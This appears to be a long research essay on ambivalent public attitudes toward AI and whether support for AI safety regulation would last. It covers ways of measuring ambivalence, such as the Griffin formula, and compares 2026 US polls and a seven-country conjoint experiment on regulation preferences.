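# Ambivalent public attitudes toward AI and the durability of support for safety regulation

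## What it means to be ambivalent about AI, and what it means for support to last

Many people are both excited and worried about artificial intelligence (AI), and a large majority want governments to regulate it more. Psychologists often treat mixed attitudes as weak, meaning that they change easily and predict behavior poorly. Support for regulation may therefore be weaker than the size of the majority suggests, since some of it comes from people with mixed feelings.

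In June 2026, 37% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them equally concerned and excited. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Even among people who say they love the technology, 57% want more regulation. People can apparently be very fond of AI and still want tighter rules for it, which suggests that feelings about AI and feelings about AI law should be treated separately.

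### Attitudes and their objects

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, favourable or unfavourable. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, who describe an attitude as a tendency to evaluate an entity with "some degree of favor or disfavor". Psychologists call that entity the attitude object, and it can be a food, a politician, a technology or a law.

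An attitude is an evaluation, such as "AI is bad", and no measurement will settle it, whereas statistics may eventually confirm or refute a belief such as "AI will raise unemployment". An attitude also differs from a passing feeling. A dieter who walks past a bakery can enjoy the smell and still disapprove of the biscuits.

Someone can be torn about AI in general but settled about wanting a law that makes companies test AI models before release, just as someone who enjoys driving can favour speed limits without inner conflict. The mixed feelings may even be the reason for the support, since safety rules are meant to keep the benefits and cut the harms. Citing earlier research, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) note in *Conditional Values* that people often back stronger oversight even when they see what AI could do for them. Mixed feelings about AI are therefore not enough to show that support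 for regulation is weak, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Albarracin and colleagues also do not make stability part of their definition of an attitude. Some attitudes are judgements that a person stored long ago and retrieves when asked, while others are worked out on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A survey records both in the same way. Many answers about AI law may well be improvised, because the subject is new and few people have ever had to make a decision about it.

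### Ambivalence and four things that resemble it

Ambivalence means that one person evaluates the same object both positively and negatively. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera, 2019), an annotated guide to the research, distinguishes potential ambivalence, which researchers compute from a person's separate positive and negative ratings, from felt ambivalence, which people report when asked whether they feel torn. The two do not always match. In experiments that the guide describes, people with mixed evaluations felt uncomfortable when they expected to have to commit themselves to a choice, but not when little depended on their answer. People who answer a poll about AI do not have to commit themselves to anything.

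Elena, an imaginary nurse, tells a pollster she is "equally concerned and excited" about AI. She has seen software pick out a tumour that a tired doctor missed, but she has also seen her father nearly lose his savings to a caller with a cloned voice. Her excitement and concern are both strong, so she is ambivalent. Other people could give the same answer, or contribute to the same poll result, for quite different reasons.

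Tom is indifferent. AI neither pleases nor bothers him much, so he picks the middle answer. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, showed how easily a survey can confuse Tom with Elena. They asked 45 people, nearly all of them students at a German university, to evaluate the words "robot" and "stapler". On a single scale from negative to positive, the two words received equivalent ratings near the middle. But the participants reported far more inner conflict and arousal over robots than over staplers. The sample is small and robots are only related to AI, but the flaw is in the scale, and polls about AI often use the same kind.

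Ines has heard the term "AI" but knows little else about it, so she has hardly any evaluations that could conflict. For that reason, Stapels and Eyssel call this state ambiguity and distinguish it from ambivalence. In practice, the two overlap. Cavazza and colleagues describe three studies by Joseph Priester and others in which people felt ambivalent simply because they thought they were uninformed and expected that conflicting information existed somewhere. So Ines might honestly say that she feels torn while holding no strong views either way.

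Marcus has read a good deal about AI and leans against it, but he is not sure he is right. He is low in what psychologists call attitude certainty, which is separate from ambivalence. His view is one-sided even though he is unsure of it, while Elena may be entirely sure of her view that AI is both good and bad.

Cavazza and colleagues credit a 1980 study by Frederick Klopfer and Theodore Madden with pointing out that respondents often use the midpoint of a scale to express ambivalence, but also use it to express neutrality or uncertainty.

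Priya, by contrast, is delighted with AI and sees no serious drawback, while her neighbour loathes it. Averaging their views makes the public look lukewarm, though neither of them has mixed feelings. Surveys can also mislead in the opposite way, by making people with mixed feelings look like two opposing camps. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In one of the five, respondents could say only whether they expected more harm or more good, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Many of them may have had mixed feelings, like Elena, but had to choose a side.

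If the public is split into camps over AI, international evidence suggests that those camps do not follow people's broader values very closely. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries to sort respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, leaving out their attitudes to AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, so every group contained large numbers on both sides. Because the survey recorded only one overall verdict from each person, it cannot show how many were also ambivalent.

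The difference between a split public and an ambivalent one matters for any forecast. Winning over Priya's neighbour would require changing the neighbour's beliefs. Elena already has reasons for both support and opposition, so she could shift a long way without learning anything new if the fraud happened to matter more to her one week than the tumour did. Whether ambivalent people actually shift like this is an empirical question, which psychologists study under the name of attitude strength.

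### What makes an attitude strong

A strong attitude is stable over time, resists persuasion, and influences behaviour and thinking. A person with a strong attitude in favour of AI safety rules would give much the same answer if asked about them again next year, and would be mostly unmoved by an advertisement warning that the rules will eliminate jobs. The attitude would also affect how the person votes, and which parts of a news story about an AI accident they notice and believe.

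Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, separate the features that define strength from those that predict it. They place ambivalence among the predictors, along with certainty and personal importance. This avoids a circular argument. If ambivalence were part of the definition of weakness, ambivalent attitudes would be weak by definition, and no study could show otherwise. Treating ambivalence as a predictor lets researchers test how much, if at all, it lowers strength.

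Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) go further and doubt that strength is a single property. They regard it as an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes and psychological processes. If they are right, there is no single answer to whether ambivalent attitudes are weak. The findings do point in more than one direction. In one pair of experiments that Cavazza and colleagues summarise, ambivalent attitudes were easier to change through persuasion but no less stable over time. Some psychologists also object to the word "weak" for people like Elena, whose positive and negative reactions are each strong, though it fits Tom much better.

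### Counting supporters and following them

Most published poll results are not enough to establish stability, one of the four marks, even though pollsters have asked the public the same questions about AI for years.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the same question of a fresh sample each time. In a panel survey, they go back to the same people. The UK Data Service's guide *Analysing change over time* explains that a repeated cross-section can show how a population or a group has changed, but not how any individual has. Lipps (2021), in *Panel Surveys*, gives the example of unemployment, where the rate can stay flat for years while people lose work and find it again more often than the flat rate suggests.

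The same arithmetic applies to AI. Pew found that 38% of adults were "equally concerned and excited" in June 2025 and 37% were a year later, or 380 and then 370 out of every 1,000. Perhaps ten people left this group and nobody joined it, or perhaps all 380 left and 370 others replaced them. The totals are consistent with both cases and everything in between, because they show only the difference between the number who left and the number who joined.

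The word "panel" can be confusing because Pew, Gallup and Ipsos also use it for the standing pools of recruited volunteers from which they draw many of their samples. Two polls from the same pool may share some respondents, but they form a panel survey in the relevant sense only if researchers compare each person's earlier and later answers, rather than just the published totals.

Panel surveys cost more, and people drop out. Lipps notes that those whose circumstances have changed are more likely to leave, which can make the remaining group look steadier than the population. Repeated questioning can also change the answers. Panel members tend to say "don't know" less often over time, and someone asked about AI every few months may form an opinion because of the interviews.

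For AI, the larger problem is a lack of good data over time. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed the surveys and called this lack striking. They found no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States and recommend that governments and research institutions fund one. A tracker that drew a new sample each year would help, but it would not show whether the same people remained supportive from one year to the next.

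### Four tests of durable support

"Will support for AI safety rules last?" contains several questions, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Test | What has to be true | What evidence can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The share in favour stays high | The same question, repeated, even with fresh samples |
| Same people | Those in favour now are still in favour later | Panel surveys |
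| Pressure | Support survives counter-arguments and costs | Experiments, questions that state a price, real campaigns |
| Action | Supporters vote, write, give or organise because of it | Records and reports of behaviour |

Three of the tests correspond to features of a strong attitude: stability, resistance to persuasion and influence on behaviour. Influence on thinking has no separate test because it shows mainly in how people handle arguments. The level test instead describes the public as a whole, which can pass even if few people hold strong attitudes.

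A very high level of support limits turnover among supporters. Suppose that 66 of 100 people favour more regulation this year, and 66 of the same 100 favour it next year. Only 34 were not in favour the first time, so at most 34 of next year's supporters can be new, and at least 32 must have been in favour both times. Up to about half of the original supporters could have left. If 86 are in favour each year, at most 14 can be new and at least 72 must have stayed. Large majorities therefore offer some reassurance that the same people remain in favour, even without panel data, but modest majorities offer very little.

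Support for regulation can last by one measure and not by another. The same people may support it for years because nobody has attacked it, then abandon it during the first well-funded campaign against a bill. Support may also survive every argument and still change no votes, because supporters care more about other things. In October 2026, 21% of Americans told Navigator Research that AI was among the top five issues for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The share in favour may also fall while the remaining supporters grow more committed, and a smaller group that writes to legislators can have more influence than a larger one that only answers polls.

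### What counts as safety regulation

Safety regulation means binding rules intended to prevent harm from AI, including mandatory testing before release, licences for developers, compulsory reporting of incidents and limits on what companies may develop. It excludes voluntary promises by companies and policies that deal with AI's effects in other ways, such as longer unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to it.

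Some pollsters ask about rules of this sort directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Far more often, pollsters ask only whether there should be more regulation of AI, and people who say yes can have very different things in mind. When Navigator Research had respondents pick their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams and cyberattacks to threats to humanity, 35% chose the economy, and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content. Someone who wants labels on fake videos counts as wanting more regulation, as does someone who wants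 to require a licence for every powerful new model, though only the second person has expressed a view on limiting development.

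## How ambivalence is measured and how common it is in opinion about AI

Many surveys ask people to rate AI on a single scale from bad to good, so people who are torn and people who are indifferent both end up near the middle. In the 1970s, psychologists addressed this problem by asking about positive and negative views separately. Pollsters have mostly kept to one question about AI and added an answer such as "equally concerned and excited". In four American polls in 2026, between 26% and 37% of respondents chose an answer of that kind. Those figures include some indifferent people and miss some ambivalent ones.

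### One scale or two

Psychologists call a scale bipolar when its two ends are opposites and neutral lies between them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, uses a bipolar scale to measure whether people think the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks. A 1 means the risks definitely outweigh the benefits, and a 7 means the reverse. Someone who thinks AI may cure cancer and may also cause a catastrophe could reasonably answer 4, and so could someone who expects it to do little good or harm.

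A "don't know" option helps only a little. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes the question "Do you think AI has a positive or negative impact on society?", with "Neutral" in the middle and "Unsure" as a separate choice. Ines, who knows little about AI, can choose "Unsure", but Elena still has to choose "Neutral", the same answer as Tom.

Kaplan (1972) proposed splitting the bipolar scale into two ratings, one from not at all to extremely favourable and the other from not at all to extremely unfavourable. People ignore the opposite side when giving each rating. In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) asked students how positive they felt about exercise "considering only the positive qualities of exercise and ignoring the negative ones", and asked a matching question about the negative qualities. The same pair of questions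 would work for AI or a law about AI.

Kaplan also combined the two ratings into one score by adding them and subtracting their difference from the sum. The result always equals twice the smaller rating, so someone whose ratings are 4 and 1 gets the same score as someone whose ratings are 1 and 1.

### The Griffin formula

Most researchers now use a different calculation, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin recommended in 1995 and which psychologists often call the Griffin formula:

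ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating and N is the negative one. The first term is their average, which measures intensity, the overall strength of the person's reactions. The second term is the absolute difference between P and N. Subtracting it lowers the score of anyone whose two ratings differ, so a high score requires positive and negative reactions that are strong and nearly equal.

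Suppose that both ratings run from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and that Elena, Tom and the delighted Priya all rate AI.

| | Positive (P) | Negative (N) | Average | Gap | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Priya | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

Elena and Tom, who scored the same on the bipolar scale, are now three points apart. Priya's negative score is simply the lowest these scales allow, and someone who loathed AI and saw nothing good in it would get the same score.

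The formula subtracts so much for imbalance that a keen user of AI with real fears can score no higher than someone who does not care. Suppose a fourth person is extremely positive about AI but also has some real worries, with ratings of 4 and 2. The average is 3 and the gap is 2, so the score is 1, the same as Tom's, even though Tom has nothing to be torn about.

Other formulas treat the stronger reaction differently. In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of one object that provokes opposing reactions of 5 and 2, and another that provokes opposing reactions of 2 and 2. Kaplan's method rates the two as equally ambivalent, the Griffin formula rates the second as much more ambivalent, and a formula that multiplies the two reactions rates the first as more ambivalent. These differences matter less across a whole sample than in single cases.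 The five formulas that Priester and Petty compared correlated with one another at .71 to .98, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and DeMarree and colleagues reached similar conclusions whichever formula they used.

*Ambivalence versus Valence* argues for analysing positive and negative ratings separately, because doing so explained conflicted feelings and behaviour more fully than a single score did. Separate ratings would also be useful in studying opinion about AI. If a country's average ambivalence rose, the combined score would not show whether worried people had become more hopeful or hopeful people more worried, and those two changes could have very different consequences for regulation.

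### Mixed ratings and the feeling of being torn

All of these formulas measure potential ambivalence. To measure felt ambivalence, Priester and Petty asked 323 psychology students how conflicted, mixed and indecisive their reactions were to topics including abortion, affirmative action, hamburgers, wall paint and their own mothers. About half an hour before or after, the same students rated their positive and negative reactions to each topic on separate scales from 0 to 10.

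Of the five formulas, Griffin's best matched the students' feelings, but its correlation with felt ambivalence was only .44. Thompson and colleagues had found a correlation of .40. DeMarree and colleagues asked 105 students about ten topics and found an average of .50. They calculate that even the best formulas in earlier work explained only about 27% of the variation in how torn people felt. Knowing that someone sees both good and bad in AI is therefore a rather poor guide to whether they feel conflicted about it.

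The students' answers also show the weakness in the formula. When the weaker reaction was 0 or 1 out of 10, a stronger opposite reaction went with slightly less felt conflict, as the formula predicts. When the weaker reaction was above 1, the strength of the opposite reaction made no detectable difference. The Griffin formula gives ratings of 4 and 4 a score of 4, and ratings of 10 and 4 a score of only 1, but the students' reports showed no sign of such a gap in how torn they felt.

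Some of the mismatch between potential and felt ambivalence is probably measurement error, but people can also feel torn for reasons the two ratings do not capture. They may disagree with someone they are close to, or wish they held a different attitude. When DeMarree and colleagues asked 133 students about exercise, half wanted a different attitude, nearly always a more positive one. An office worker who enjoys using a chatbot but thinks she should rely on it less might be in a similar position. In the study of ten topics, students gave their most mixed ratings to Walmart but felt most torn about the war in Iraq.

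In that study, only about an eighth of the variation in felt ambivalence came from some students being more conflicted than others about everything. This fits the earlier point that a person can be torn about AI but not about a law on AI.

DeMarree and colleagues also cite evidence that potential and felt ambivalence match more closely when a decision is near. People could therefore feel conflicted when facing a ballot measure, or an employer's demand that they use AI, even if they did not feel that way when answering a poll.

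### From robots to AI

Stapels and Eyssel's comparison of robots and staplers shows that a bipolar scale can miss large differences in ambivalence. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), the average rating was 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. Participants then answered three questions about felt ambivalence, including one on how far they had "conflicting thoughts and feelings". Ambivalence on these questions averaged 5.70 out of 9 for robots and 2.99 for staplers. The Griffin formula, applied to separate positive and negative ratings, showed the difference less clearly, with scores of 4.31 for robots and 2.34 for staplers.

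Stapels and Eyssel also describe an earlier questionnaire on humanoid robots, which measured positive and negative attitudes separately. Among 1,000 Japanese respondents, the correlation between the two was .01, so how much people liked robots barely predicted how much they disliked them.

Positive and negative attitudes toward AI are partly separate. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway asked 99 British workers in May 2019 how far they agreed with 32 statements, half favourable to AI and half unfavourable. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. Of the 20 statements they kept, 12 formed a positive group and eight a negative one. People who were keener on AI also tended to be less worried about it, with a correlation of .59, but there were many exceptions. Schepman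 and Rodway also tested whether all 20 statements measured one thing, found that they fell well short, and advised against averaging them into a single score.

In that sample, 86 of the 99 people agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, and 75 agreed that its rise threatens people's job security. Only 13 did not agree with the first statement and 24 with the second, so at least 62 must have agreed with both. People can agree with both without feeling torn, but the overlap does show that people commonly expect both good and bad effects from AI.

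The sample was small and predates ChatGPT, but Schepman and Rodway found the same two groups of statements again in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022). *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) also found them, using a ten-statement version with a representative British sample of 500 people in 2024. Part of the separation may come from the questionnaire itself, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which makes positive and negative answers look more independent than they are.

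### The 2026 polls

Pollsters rarely have room for 20 statements. The best-known short question is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned or more concerned than excited. A third answer, which Pew always lists last, was "equally concerned and excited". Navigator Research instead reported how many people were more hopeful, more anxious, or equally hopeful and anxious.

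Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, surveyed 2,036 people online. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, Fathom counted people as excited, concerned or both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers a survey in which 1,330 citizens predicted AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, rather than reporting their feelings about AI. They could answer that the impact would be equally positive and negative.

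| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Mixed answer | Chose it | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June | Equally concerned and excited | 37% | 9% | 52% |
| Navigator Research | October | Equally hopeful and anxious | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Fathom, via Axios | January–February | Both excited and concerned | 35% | 40% | 23% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Equally positive and negative | 32% | 17% | 42% |

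Pew and Fathom found almost the same share of people with mixed feelings, but the other respondents leaned in opposite directions. In Pew's survey, the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited by nearly six to one, whereas in Fathom's the excited were well ahead. Differences between the samples may explain some of this, as nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly. The question may matter too, because Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, which some people may resent even if they like the technology.

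Fathom's mixed answer fits anyone who feels both worried and excited, while Pew's fits only people who feel both equally. Someone who is very worried and slightly excited could truthfully choose Fathom's answer but not Pew's. If the surveys were otherwise the same, Fathom's answer should therefore attract more people. It attracted slightly fewer, so other differences between the surveys must have lowered Fathom's share relative to Pew's.

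Navigator offered answers much like Pew's, but 11 points fewer people chose the mixed one. A likely reason is that Navigator asked about hope and Pew about excitement, and people feel hopeful more easily. A patient waiting for a new treatment might be hopeful about AI but not excited to see it in every app, so she could choose Navigator's hopeful answer over the mixed one. Also, 7% of Navigator's respondents gave none of the three main answers, compared with 1% of Pew's, so Navigator's mixed group may be missing some undecided people who would have chosen Pew's middle answer.

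Pew's survey suggests that some of the people who say they are equally concerned and excited about AI are unsure or indifferent. When Pew asked separately whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs, 14% of respondents chose "not sure" and 10% chose "will not make much difference". The question about excitement and concern has no such answers, so people who were unsure or indifferent had to pick a side, say they were equally concerned and excited, or skip the question, and hardly anyone skipped it.

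The four polls differ in wording, subject, sample and date, so comparing them cannot show how much any one difference affects the results. To measure that, a pollster would have to randomly assign different versions of the question within one survey.

### What the middle answer hides

In terms of the Griffin formula, an "equally" answer shows that a person's two reactions match but not how strong they are, so it fits both Elena and Tom.

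Pew's question also misses ambivalent people who lean one way. Someone who rates their concern at 4 and their excitement at 3 has a Griffin score of 2.5, higher than the 2 for someone who rates both at only 2. Pew's question would put the first person in the "more concerned" group and the second in the middle. Some of the 52% who told Pew they were more concerned than excited are therefore probably quite ambivalent, but the published figures don't show how many.

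Annenberg's results suggest that some people see both sides of AI without choosing the mixed answer. While 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, only 17% expected a positive effect on the country overall. At least 40% therefore expected AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country as a whole, more than the 32% who predicted an equal balance.

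In Navigator's poll, the share of people who leaned neither hopeful nor anxious about AI was almost the same among frequent users (34%) as among people who seldom or never used it (31%). Frequent users leaned hopeful by 40% to 26%, while the others leaned anxious by 58% to 11%. These figures give no particular support to the idea that using AI turns anxious people first ambivalent and then hopeful, although the shares could still match by coincidence if it did.

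### Rating risks and benefits separately

The American survey closest to Kaplan's method is from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports the answers of 2,519 people surveyed in October 2025. One set of questions began "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for", and another asked how beneficial it would be. Each set covered society, the average American and the respondent personally, with five answer options from "not at all" to "very".

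Because everyone answered both sets of questions, the totals put limits on how many people gave mixed answers. 85.6% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society, and 75.0% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. Those figures add up to 160.6%, so at least 60.6% of respondents must have said both. A stricter test counts only people who called AI "mostly" or "very" risky and also "mostly" or "very" beneficial. Their share cannot exceed the smaller of the totals for those two groups of answers.

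| Effects on | At least somewhat risky | At least somewhat beneficial | Said both | "Mostly" or "very" on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 85.6% | 75.0% | 60.6% or more | 25.5% or less |
| The average American | 76.9% | 73.4% | 50.3% or more | 22.7% or less |
| The respondent personally | 58.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% or more | 24.1% or less |

A clear majority of Americans thus see at least some risk and some benefit to society from AI, while no more than about a quarter see a great deal of each. Whether most Americans are ambivalent about AI depends on how much risk and benefit a person must see to count as ambivalent. The Griffin formula gives each person a degree of ambivalence but leaves the researcher to choose the cutoff.

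At least 60.6% of respondents saw both risk and benefit in AI for society, and at least 27.0% saw both for their own lives. The true shares could be closer together than these minimums. The minimum is lower for people's own lives mainly because far fewer people thought AI would be risky for themselves than for society. Some of the mixed opinion that polls record may concern a danger that people expect others to face.

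Eom and colleagues did not calculate ambivalence scores, but they describe "a large amount of ambivalence" about the benefits of AI because about half of respondents chose the middle answer, "somewhat beneficial". That reading is doubtful. The scale runs from no benefit to a great deal, so the middle answer indicates a moderate benefit. A person who finds AI somewhat beneficial and not at all risky is mildly in favour of it, not ambivalent. Identifying ambivalence would require comparing each person's answers about benefits and risks, but the published tables report the two questions separately.

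No nationally representative survey appears to have reported how many people are ambivalent about AI using both separate positive and negative ratings and direct questions about feeling torn. The Wisconsin survey separately measures perceived risks and benefits, and the ten-statement British scale separately measures positive and negative attitudes, but neither includes questions about feeling conflicted. A fuller measure would need only five questions, two for the separate ratings and the three on felt ambivalence that Stapels and Eyssel used. Pollsters could ask the same five about a law requiring safety tests for AI. The 2026 figures all describe mixed feelings about the technology itself, and 57% of those in the Annenberg poll who expected equal good and harm said the government had done too little to regulate it.

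## What people say they want done about AI, and how firm the answer is

People who expect AI to do equal good and harm are somewhat less likely than others to want more regulation, but most of them still want it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 57% of this group said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% of all respondents, which implies about 69% among the rest.

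People can feel differently about AI and about a law governing it. Elena, the nurse, may be torn about the technology but sure she wants rules for it. Or she may be torn about the rules too, without realising it, because nobody has told her about their drawbacks. The size of a majority in a poll cannot show which is true.

### Two explanations for the same majority

According to the safeguard explanation, mixed feelings about AI could produce steady support for safety rules. Someone may want both software that finds tumours and protection from callers with cloned voices, and expect safety rules to help provide both. If a news story made that person more hopeful or more worried for a week, they would still have a reason to support the rules.

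Alternatively, Elena could be telling the pollster she wants "more regulation" because the question doesn't make her weigh the protection against anything she would lose. If the pollster added that the rules would delay the tumour software by a year, her mixed feelings about AI would become mixed feelings about the rules.

Under both explanations, a large majority should support regulation when the question is simple. If the safeguard explanation is right, people who like AI should want rules too, and support should hold when a question mentions a downside of regulation. If the easy-answer explanation is right, support should drop once a downside is mentioned, and people should approve of almost anything called regulation, including proposals with opposing aims. Which explanation is right could also depend on the downside.

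### How large the majorities are

General questions about AI regulation in 2026 produced majorities from a little under 60% to nearly 80%. In October, 66% of respondents told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, describes a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) covers a poll for a Harvard research centre, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. At the lower end, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports support from 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

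| Source | Poll commissioned by | Date in 2026 | What respondents endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Itself, an advocacy group | June | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78% |
| Balara | Fox News | May | Federal action on AI regulation is urgent | 77% |
| MediaPost | Harvard's Center for American Political Studies | Autumn | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% |
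| Navigator Research | Itself | October | More regulation of AI | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Itself | February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Axios | Vanderbilt University | March | Regulating AI | 56–61% by party |

The questions with the highest support tend to describe regulation more attractively, for example by calling a proposed agency bipartisan. In the AI Policy Institute's question, the standards would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The alternative, which few people would choose, left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The institute also drew its 1,007 likely voters from online panels that anyone can join, which makes the sample less reliable than a random one. The plainer questions suggest that general support is closer to six in ten or two-thirds.

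*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults held that view in September 2026, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll, in which only half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. A group launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned that poll, so a sponsor with a stake in the issue does not always get the higher number. People who think AI is moving too fast also may not want a law, because they could blame the companies and still expect regulators to make things worse.

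### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

The most direct evidence that people judge AI and its regulation separately comes from a survey in May 2021. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, asked 3,524 American adults whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates a whole set of assumed links at once. Here the links ran from people's backgrounds and values to the benefit they expected from AI, and from all of these to their support for using and governing it.

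Expected benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, but was a much weaker predictor of support for managing or regulating it. Some groups' views also suggest that support for regulation is more than opposition to AI. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit from AI and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit and were more supportive of both using and regulating AI.

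O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 online master's students in computing and analytics, most of whom worked in technical jobs. On a five-point scale, the students supported using AI 1.17 points more than the public did, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation.

These results show that people's views of AI are a poor guide to their views of AI law, but they do not explain why so many want the law. If people said yes to regulation out of habit, their answers would also have little to do with their feelings about AI, because they would say yes whether or not they expected to benefit. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it did not ask separately about the harm people expected, so it cannot identify those who were ambivalent.

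Navigator Research's figures from October 2026 offer somewhat more support for the safeguard explanation. Frequent users of AI and people who love it have the most to lose from rules that slow it down, yet 57% of those who love AI wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users, only four points below the public as a whole. But the question did not mention any loss, so they may not have considered one.

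### An experiment in seven countries

Asking people to choose between kinds of regulation is a harder test than asking whether they want more of it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

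Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, relied on rules from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short account of the benefits and dangers of AI in that field. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

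The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A minus sign means the opposite feature did better.

| | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
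| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features, though in India and China its effect was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The preference was nearly the same for workplaces, policing and warfare.

The 12.5 points understate the preference a little, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not affect the choice. Where the purposes differed, the figures imply that the safety proposal won about 61% of the time overall and 65% in the United States, a clear but not overwhelming lead. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters whether to focus on safety review or on the opportunities of AI, 69% chose safety review and 19% opportunity.

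Part of the difference comes from the experiment's format, which had no "not sure" option and gave people two other features to think about. Careless answers also pull results toward an even split, and 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed. The preference for safety seems real, but more modest when innovation is described just as appealingly.

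The ratings better fit the explanation that people approve of regulation because it is easy to do so in a survey. The experiment estimates that the least popular design, national self-regulation by technology firms to promote innovation, would average about 4.5 out of 7. The most popular, international rules that governments write to protect people's safety, would average about 4.8. Both are above 4, the neutral point. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that support for regulation is broad and does not depend on the design. But the first design is close to what opponents of safety regulation want. If people mildly approve of both that and its opposite, their approval of "regulation" is weak evidence that they support safety rules. The averages may also combine people with firm but opposing preferences, though the small gap between the designs suggests there were probably few of them.

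Before the experiment, respondents also rated how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average was 5.28, just above "somewhat agree". Agreement was higher among people who were older, better educated, richer or more knowledgeable about AI, but was not clearly related to ideology or trust in government. People who saw AI as a risk agreed only slightly more, with a correlation of .11.

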